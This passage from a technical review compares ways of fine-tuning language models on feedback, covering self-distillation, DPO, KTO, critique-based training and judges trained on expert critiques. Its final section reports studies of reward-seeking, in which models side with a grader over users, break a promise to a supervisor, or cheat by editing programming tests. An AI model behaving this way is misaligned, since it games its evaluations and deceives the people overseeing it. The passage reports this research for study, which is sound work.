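| Chemistry | +36 / −5.7 | +33 / −0.8 | +36 / −2.4 |
| Grid directions | +72 / −7.7 | +61 / −1.6 | +54 / −0.6 |
| Grid directions, rotated | +97 / −13.1 | +88 / −1.8 | +26 / −0.8 |
| Arithmetic in base nine | +59 / −7.9 | +51 / −2.8 | +34 / −3.3 |

SFT produced the largest gains on several tasks but also the most forgetting. Across matched runs, training on the teacher's responses scored a median of 8 points higher than training on the student's own responses on the two contradictory tasks, and made little difference on the others. A student that still calculates in base ten rarely writes anything where base nine would come up, so correcting its own text teaches it less.

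Whether the student or the teacher wrote the responses made less than a point of difference to general skills, which seems to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' findings. A likely reason is that the teacher is a copy of the student, so its text stays fairly close to what the student might write. Both studies then fit the view that distance from the original model matters more than whether the student wrote each response. SFT also raises the probability of one given token at each position, whereas self-distillation matches a whole distribution, so who wrote the responses doesn't by itself explain the loss of general skills under SFT.

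Zuin and colleagues also tried replacing the reference solution in the teacher's prompt with feedback. After each student response, either GPT-5 mini or the current student wrote a few short instructions for that prompt. Both saw the reference but were told not to reveal the answer. On chemistry, the student's feedback on its own responses produced gains up to those of the best SFT run, so a separate critic was not essential when the reference was available. On base nine, the team tried GPT-5 mini only in preliminary runs, where it had trouble accepting the unusual arithmetic and reasoned at such length that full runs would have cost too much.

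Feedback worked best when the teacher's weights stayed fixed or slowly followed the student's. When they followed faster, the student ended up less accurate than before training. The feedback results come from one model, with two runs per setting.

The content of the teacher's prompt also mattered. In another test, the teacher wrote the responses but saw only the final answer in base nine. After training, fewer than 4% of the student's calculations that revealed which base it was using were in base nine. When the teacher saw the full solution and the update rate was suitable, at least 89% were in base nine.

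### One round of annotation or several

A fixed dataset is usually enough when it contains good, complete targets that are close to what the model would write. Light edits and rewrites by the model should be close more often than answers written from scratch. Recorded examples are also the better choice when the model never shows the wanted behaviour unprompted. The dataset doesn't have to be large. In a comparison by Ren and colleagues with equal numbers of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 solutions gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, while one pass over 20,000 gave 48.0%.

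Annotations of a model's faults go out of date sooner. Once training has made "1913" unlikely, penalising it again does almost nothing, and the model may have begun to make a mistake that no annotator has seen. Developers then need feedback on new outputs. The benefit of this new feedback varies a good deal. Four rounds of new critiques improved CUT by less than a point over training on recorded critiques, whereas most of the feedback-conditional policy's gain came from its online stage.

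Each round of human feedback takes considerable time and money. At the pace of CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators, marking and comparing 1,000 new pairs of answers would take about 126 hours. At the rate Chen and colleagues paid, critiques and repairs for 1,000 programs would cost $23,000. In *Text2Grad*, GPT-4o's feedback on 1,000 responses cost about a dollar. When feedback is that cheap, generating the responses can become the larger expense. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, sampled 64 answers per prompt for GRPO.

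A compromise that needs less human annotation is to have people annotate once, train a judge or critic on their annotations, and apply it to fresh responses, as Swamy and colleagues did. This works only while the new responses resemble those the judge learned from, so Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human labels during training.

A developer can use the KL divergence on the new task as a warning that training on a fixed dataset is moving the model too far from the original. Measuring it requires no data from old tasks, and one set of responses from the original model is enough to track it, because the average is over that model's text. No value is known to be safe for every model, so the developer still has to test some old skills directly.

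Developers can also do the fresh sampling once, by training one model with reinforcement learning and saving its correct answers as a fixed dataset, as Lin and colleagues did. For a different starting model, though, those answers are again another model's text, and training on them may move it further from its starting point.

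## How these methods compare with training on preferences

Developers can also avoid reinforcement learning by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on recorded comparisons with a supervised loss. Annotators make only one choice per comparison. Methods that use richer feedback, such as critiques, marks or edits, therefore have to outperform DPO as well as RLHF to justify the extra work.

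### From the reward objective to DPO

The best policy for RLHF's penalised reward is the reference model tilted towards high rewards:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( R(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took logarithms and solved for the reward:

R(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute the last term, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt. The reward model's loss depends only on the gap between two rewards, so the term cancels. Putting the policy in training, π_θ, in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

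L = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

The policy also serves as the reward model. Its implied reward for a response is β times the log of the ratio of its probability for that response to the reference model's.

Suppose training has made a preferred response 1.65 times as likely as it was under the reference model (a log-ratio of +0.5) and a rejected one 0.22 times as likely (a log-ratio of −1.5). With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.2. Under the model's implied rewards, the preferred response then has only a σ(0.2) = 55% chance of winning the comparison, and the loss is −log 0.55 = 0.60, compared with 0.69 before training. For an 88% chance, the log-ratios would have to differ by 20, which over 200 tokens takes a change of only about 10% per token.

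Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, both with weight β σ(−margin), which is 0.045 here. The weight approaches β when the model confidently ranks a pair in the wrong order, and zero when it confidently ranks the pair in the right order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and short dialogues.

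### Labels for single responses

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but many products collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such labels. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. If r is the log-ratio log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), the losses are

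- for a good response: λ_D [ 1 − σ( β(r − z₀) ) ]
- for a bad response: λ_U [ 1 − σ( β(z₀ − r) ) ]

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). To compute it with little compute, the method pairs each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt and averages the log-ratios, replacing a negative average with zero. If the model raises the probability of everything in the batch, z₀ rises too, and the loss on good responses barely falls. With z₀ = 0 and both λ weights set to 1, the two responses in the DPO example have losses of 0.49 and 0.46, and a developer can compute either loss without the other.

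KTO also weights difficult examples differently from DPO. Suppose an annotator mislabels a pair, and the model ranks the two responses the opposite way with a margin of 5. DPO gives this pair nearly twice the weight it had at the start of training, while KTO gives a similarly mislabelled response about 3% of its starting weight. This protects the model from bad labels, but KTO can also ignore a correct label that conflicts strongly with the model's current scores.

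The λ weights compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_D to 10–15 times λ_U when there is one good response for every ten bad ones. When they discarded 90% of the good responses, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO on the remaining data still beat one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

KTO therefore falls between filtering and preference training. It needs no more annotation than a filter, but the model also learns from the bad responses. Like DPO, though, it lowers the probability of a whole response without any information about what was wrong with it. *MR-Align* (2025) uses a version of KTO to train reasoning models to be more factual.

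### Comparisons on the same data

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the losses on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored and criticised four responses to each instruction. They took a 7-billion-parameter model after SFT and trained it on the data once. The benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and varied reasoning tasks (BBH). ORPO is a preference loss that needs no reference model.

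| Training | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| ORPO | 36.5 | 47.5 | 57.1 | 29.5 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |

DPO hardly improved on SFT, and KTO's advantage came almost entirely from two benchmarks. KTO was also sensitive to its settings. Halving the weight on good responses lowered its BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5, well below the starting model's.

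In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the team trained seven models, from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, on the same mixture of human preference data. They compared DPO with conditioning, using SFT with a "good" or "bad" token before each response, as Korbak and colleagues did in pretraining. They also tested an offline version of PPO that gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. Up to 7 billion parameters, none of these methods did much better than plain SFT. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, DPO and offline PPO were significantly better than conditioning.

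This is evidence against simple control tokens at larger scales, but it doesn't cover conditioning on more informative feedback. It is also surprising that offline PPO matched DPO on every model except the largest, since its rewards contained no more information than KTO's labels. Offline PPO was harder to tune, however.

Two comparisons from 2025 suggest that the choice of loss is only part of the explanation. Swamy and colleagues found that training on fresh responses improved DPO, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that it reduced forgetting. Neither tested KTO, so their results don't extend the comparison in the table above to reinforcement learning.

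Developers can also combine methods. Olmo 3, an open model that Kleine Buening and colleagues used in their experiments, was trained in separate SFT and DPO stages, and the 2026 pipelines that Lambert describes combine SFT with reinforcement learning.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Medium, trained on 100 pairs, and the table shows the average log-probability of each response.

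| Passes through the data | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Few developers would make 1,000 passes through 100 pairs, but the preferred responses had already lost probability after 100 passes. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven other papers that report the same tendency.

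The lost probability goes to other responses, and the loss function does not control which ones. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-word answers, and showed that the probability can move to answers opposite in meaning to the preferred one. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that gained included "No" and "Never".

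A simplified calculation shows why similar answers cause this. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its internal state by a vector stored for that token. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors have two components, one for negation and one for how common the word is in everyday speech:

| Token | Negation | Everyday use | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
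|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| "Never" | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| "Yes" | −2 | 1 | +3 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves −1 for negation and +1 for everyday use. The step therefore moves the model away from negation, which the two words share, and towards "Yes". The loss still falls, because "No" goes from 18 to 133 times as likely as "Never". Real training also changes the token vectors, but this example keeps them fixed.

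In longer responses, the model's internal states matter as well. Let H⁺ be the sum of these states over all the positions in the preferred response, and H⁻ the sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues measure similarity with

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The score is zero when the two responses are identical and usually negative when the model represents them very differently. It is positive when the model's representation of the rejected response points in the same direction as that of the preferred response and is longer. In tests on UltraFeedback, training on groups of pairs with higher scores always lowered the preferred response's probability more, while training on pairs with low scores raised it.

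When Razin and colleagues grouped pairs by edit distance, the preferred responses gained probability in almost every group, so a small edit is not risky in itself. The risk comes from pairs whose responses the model represents similarly, which a developer can find before training with one pass through the data. Edits that change only the wording seem more likely to cause trouble than those that reverse a fact, though the researchers did not test this.

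In the most serious example, which involved safety, Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests. If only one answer was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. Although these pairs never favored a harmful answer over a refusal, DPO on them lowered the model's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

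Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the fall. Adding an SFT loss on the preferred responses also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used this kind of SFT loss and found that the preferred responses' implied reward stayed within 0.08 of zero while the rejected responses' fell to −14.2. It did not include a run without the SFT loss, so it doesn't show how much the loss contributed.

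Displacement often does no harm, because the probability can move to other good responses. Preventing it may even make a model worse at ordinary conversation. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with two fixes, one of which was the extra SFT term. With either fix, the model scored roughly half as high as with plain DPO. The paper was promoting a different method, so the fixes may not have had the best settings. Displacement is more worrying where few answers are acceptable, as in refusals and mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several papers in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

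The unlikelihood loss has the same weakness, since it also lowers the probability of some text without specifying what should replace it. SFT on a corrected answer specifies a replacement, and so does self-distillation, which gives a target probability for every token. This is the clearest technical advantage of corrections over comparisons.

### CUT and DPO on the same prompts

Xu and colleagues compared contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT) with DPO on UltraFeedback, using the same instructions and responses for both. CUT learned from a written critique of each response, while DPO learned from every pair of differently scored responses to the same instruction, up to six pairs per instruction. With 1,000 instructions, CUT scored 37.5 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval with one starting model and 23.0 points higher with the other. It scored slightly lower than DPO on ARC (science questions)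 and HellaSwag (commonsense reasoning).

Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO had an advantage on those two benchmarks because both involve ranking given answers, which resembles DPO's training. That can't be the whole explanation, since MMLU and TruthfulQA also involve ranking answers and DPO had no such lead there. When they increased the number of instructions, up to 3,000, CUT generally matched or outperformed DPO.

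The comparison used the same responses for CUT and DPO but different feedback. CUT needs critiques that find fault, so it used the new ones from GPT-4, while DPO used UltraFeedback's original scores. CUT therefore had a second round of GPT-4 annotation, written to suit its loss, and GPT-4 also judged the AlpacaEval answers. A fairer test would have had GPT-4 rescore the responses for DPO when it wrote the critiques for CUT.

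The losses also differ in how directly they train a model to write good answers. CUT trains on acceptable responses and on the unflagged words in faulty ones, while DPO only widens the gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that models trained with DPO without SFT first tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. If Xu and colleagues trained a DPO model without SFT, some of CUT's lead over it would come from that omission.

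The result is still useful for a developer with a small dataset and access to a strong critic. It does not show that critiques beat comparisons in general, or that they would keep the same lead with a better-prepared model and hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

### Information, cost and failure

The table compares the main approaches by what happens to a faulty response and how the feedback can mislead the model.

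| Approach | Feedback | What the model learns from a faulty response | How training can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, then SFT | Score | Nothing | It selects responses the scorer overrates |
| KTO | Good or bad | To make the whole response less likely | Bad labels from careless or mistaken users |
| DPO | Better or worse | To make it less likely relative to another response | It learns irrelevant differences, such as length |
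| CUT | Critique | To make the flagged words less likely | It flags the wrong words |
| Rewriting, then SFT | Critique or edit | What the corrected version looks like | It copies the rewriter's habits or unsupported facts |
| Self-distillation | Critique or reply | New probabilities for every token | It adopts the user's mistakes |
| RLHF | Comparisons | To make low-scoring responses less likely, including new ones | It finds and exploits errors in the reward model |

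A label on one response is probably the easiest feedback to collect, since people can give it while using a product. Comparing long answers is much slower, but explaining the choice can add little time. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators needed only 9% more time to also mark passages, and their marks led to better training pairs. Repairing programs by hand takes far more work.

These costs matter less when a model writes the feedback, but the accuracy of that feedback matters more. A wrong comparison reverses one pair, while a wrong critique can add a false fact to a rewrite or penalize a correct word. Comparisons also make it easier to check whether annotators agree, because two annotators can write very different critiques of the same answer and both be right.

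Comparisons work better when people can tell which answer is better but can't explain why, as with humour or tone, while critiques and edits work better when someone can name the fault, such as a wrong date.

### Using critiques to train the judge

A developer can use critiques and reinforcement learning together by training a judge on the critiques and then optimising the policy against the judge's scores. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on tasks with no definite right answer. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert whose time would be scarce. The procedure had four steps:

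1. The expert writes detailed critiques of the policy's responses and gives each a score.
2. A copy of the policy learns to judge by predicting the expert's critiques and scores.
3. The policy trains against this judge with GRPO.
4. After a few hundred steps, the expert criticises new responses, the judge trains on them, and the policy continues.

Without such updates, the policy over-optimises the judge's scores, which keep rising while the expert's begin to fall. Ye and Benton measured success as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements.

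| Judge | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8% | 39% |
| Given a rubric based on critiques | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned on 3,000 critiques, with 1,500 more each round | about 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned with the largest set of critiques | 100% | 100% |

For stories, the method in the third row needed as few as a twentieth as many expert judgements as direct training, and the method in the last row needed a third as many. For experiment plans, fine-tuning achieved the full improvement with a tenth as many. Changing only the judge's prompt was much less effective, especially after the first round.

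The critiques seem to have been essential. For stories, Ye and Benton also trained a judge on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as in the last row. The policy over-optimised against this judge within 200 steps in every round. A judge trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both.

However, the judge trained on scores also gave its verdict without writing any reasoning first, so the comparison changed two things. The untrained judge did reason but recovered only 8% of the improvement, so reasoning alone was not enough. The experiment still doesn't separate the information in the critiques from the benefit of learning how an expert reasons.

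Ye and Benton explain when a judge should help by considering a small training step. To a first approximation, the step changes the expert's average score by an amount proportional to

E[ R_expert × A_judge ]

where A_judge is how far the judge rates a response above the average for its prompt. The expert's score should rise if the two tend to agree about which responses are better than average. But this agreement weakens as training changes the responses, and in some later rounds the expert's score fell even though the agreement was still positive. A developer therefore can't check a judge once and then trust it for the whole run.

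These results make a good case for combining critiques with reinforcement learning when expert time is the main expense. However, they come from only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and the expert was an AI, which may be more consistent than people. The policy also still learns to maximise a score, which is a separate concern.

### Learning to please the grader

A model over-optimises when it exploits errors in a score, which it can do without any concept of being scored. A reward-seeking model has a concept of the grader and changes its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of text showed that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

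A model that learns to pursue reward may behave well only while it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. Supervised learning on recorded text might seem to avoid this problem, since it gives the model no reward to pursue.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking by changing what models believe about the grader. For a harmless choice in programming style, the steps were as follows:

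1. Write thousands of fictional articles and memos in which the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses style A.
4. Subtract the second copy's rate from the first copy's.

The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader and −100 for one that always follows users. Using two opposed preferences matters because a model told only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it.

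The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their preferences between parties other than the grader changed much less.

A second experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

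| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early checkpoint did, so it had not simply become less honest. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), examines other explanations, such as later checkpoints remembering the fictional documents better, and finds none that accounts for the trend. But the evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary reinforcement learning comes from one training run and mostly short tasks.

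Højmark and colleagues also studied two models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained with reinforcement learning to pass programming tests. Both models had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

Supervised learning can also produce a model that tries to please its grader. To check their measurement, the researchers built one from gpt-oss-120b using SFT alone. They instructed the model to act on the grader's behalf, kept the examples where it did, rewrote its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and trained on the result. On short Python tasks, the trained model favoured the grader over users by 81 points on one choice of style. The researchers caution that so little SFT data probably taught surface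 patterns more than deep preferences. Still, a developer who trains a new model on the outputs of a reward-seeking one could pass on some of its habits without reinforcement learning.

Their main experiments did not include models trained on ordinary feedback with SFT, CUT, self-distillation or DPO, so they can't show whether those methods lead to less reward-seeking than reinforcement learning does. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same feedback, each with a different method, and measure the gap in every copy. The starting model would need to have had no earlier reinforcement learning, since otherwise it might already favour the grader, as the unmodified gpt-oss-120b did.

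One round of SFT on recorded responses arguably carries less risk than reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, working out what the grader wants can succeed on almost any task, so training can reinforce that strategy even if no developer ever demonstrated it. In SFT, the model learns the strategy only if the target texts contain it or were selected in a way that favours it. The risk with DPO is less clear. DPO also has no grader's score to maximise, but a judge with consistent tastes may have chosen all the preferred responses.

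The argument weakens as supervised methods become more interactive. Repeated filtering keeps whatever scores well, and ReST over-optimised its reward model despite using only a supervised loss. The feedback-conditional policy wrote shorter and shorter answers because its reviewer praised brevity. Self-distillation from users' replies can reward flattery. None of these cases shows that a model was reasoning about its grader, but in all of them feedback favours approval at the expense of quality. Developers therefore still need to check whether the people or models giving feedback are rewarding the right things, even when the loss contains no reward.
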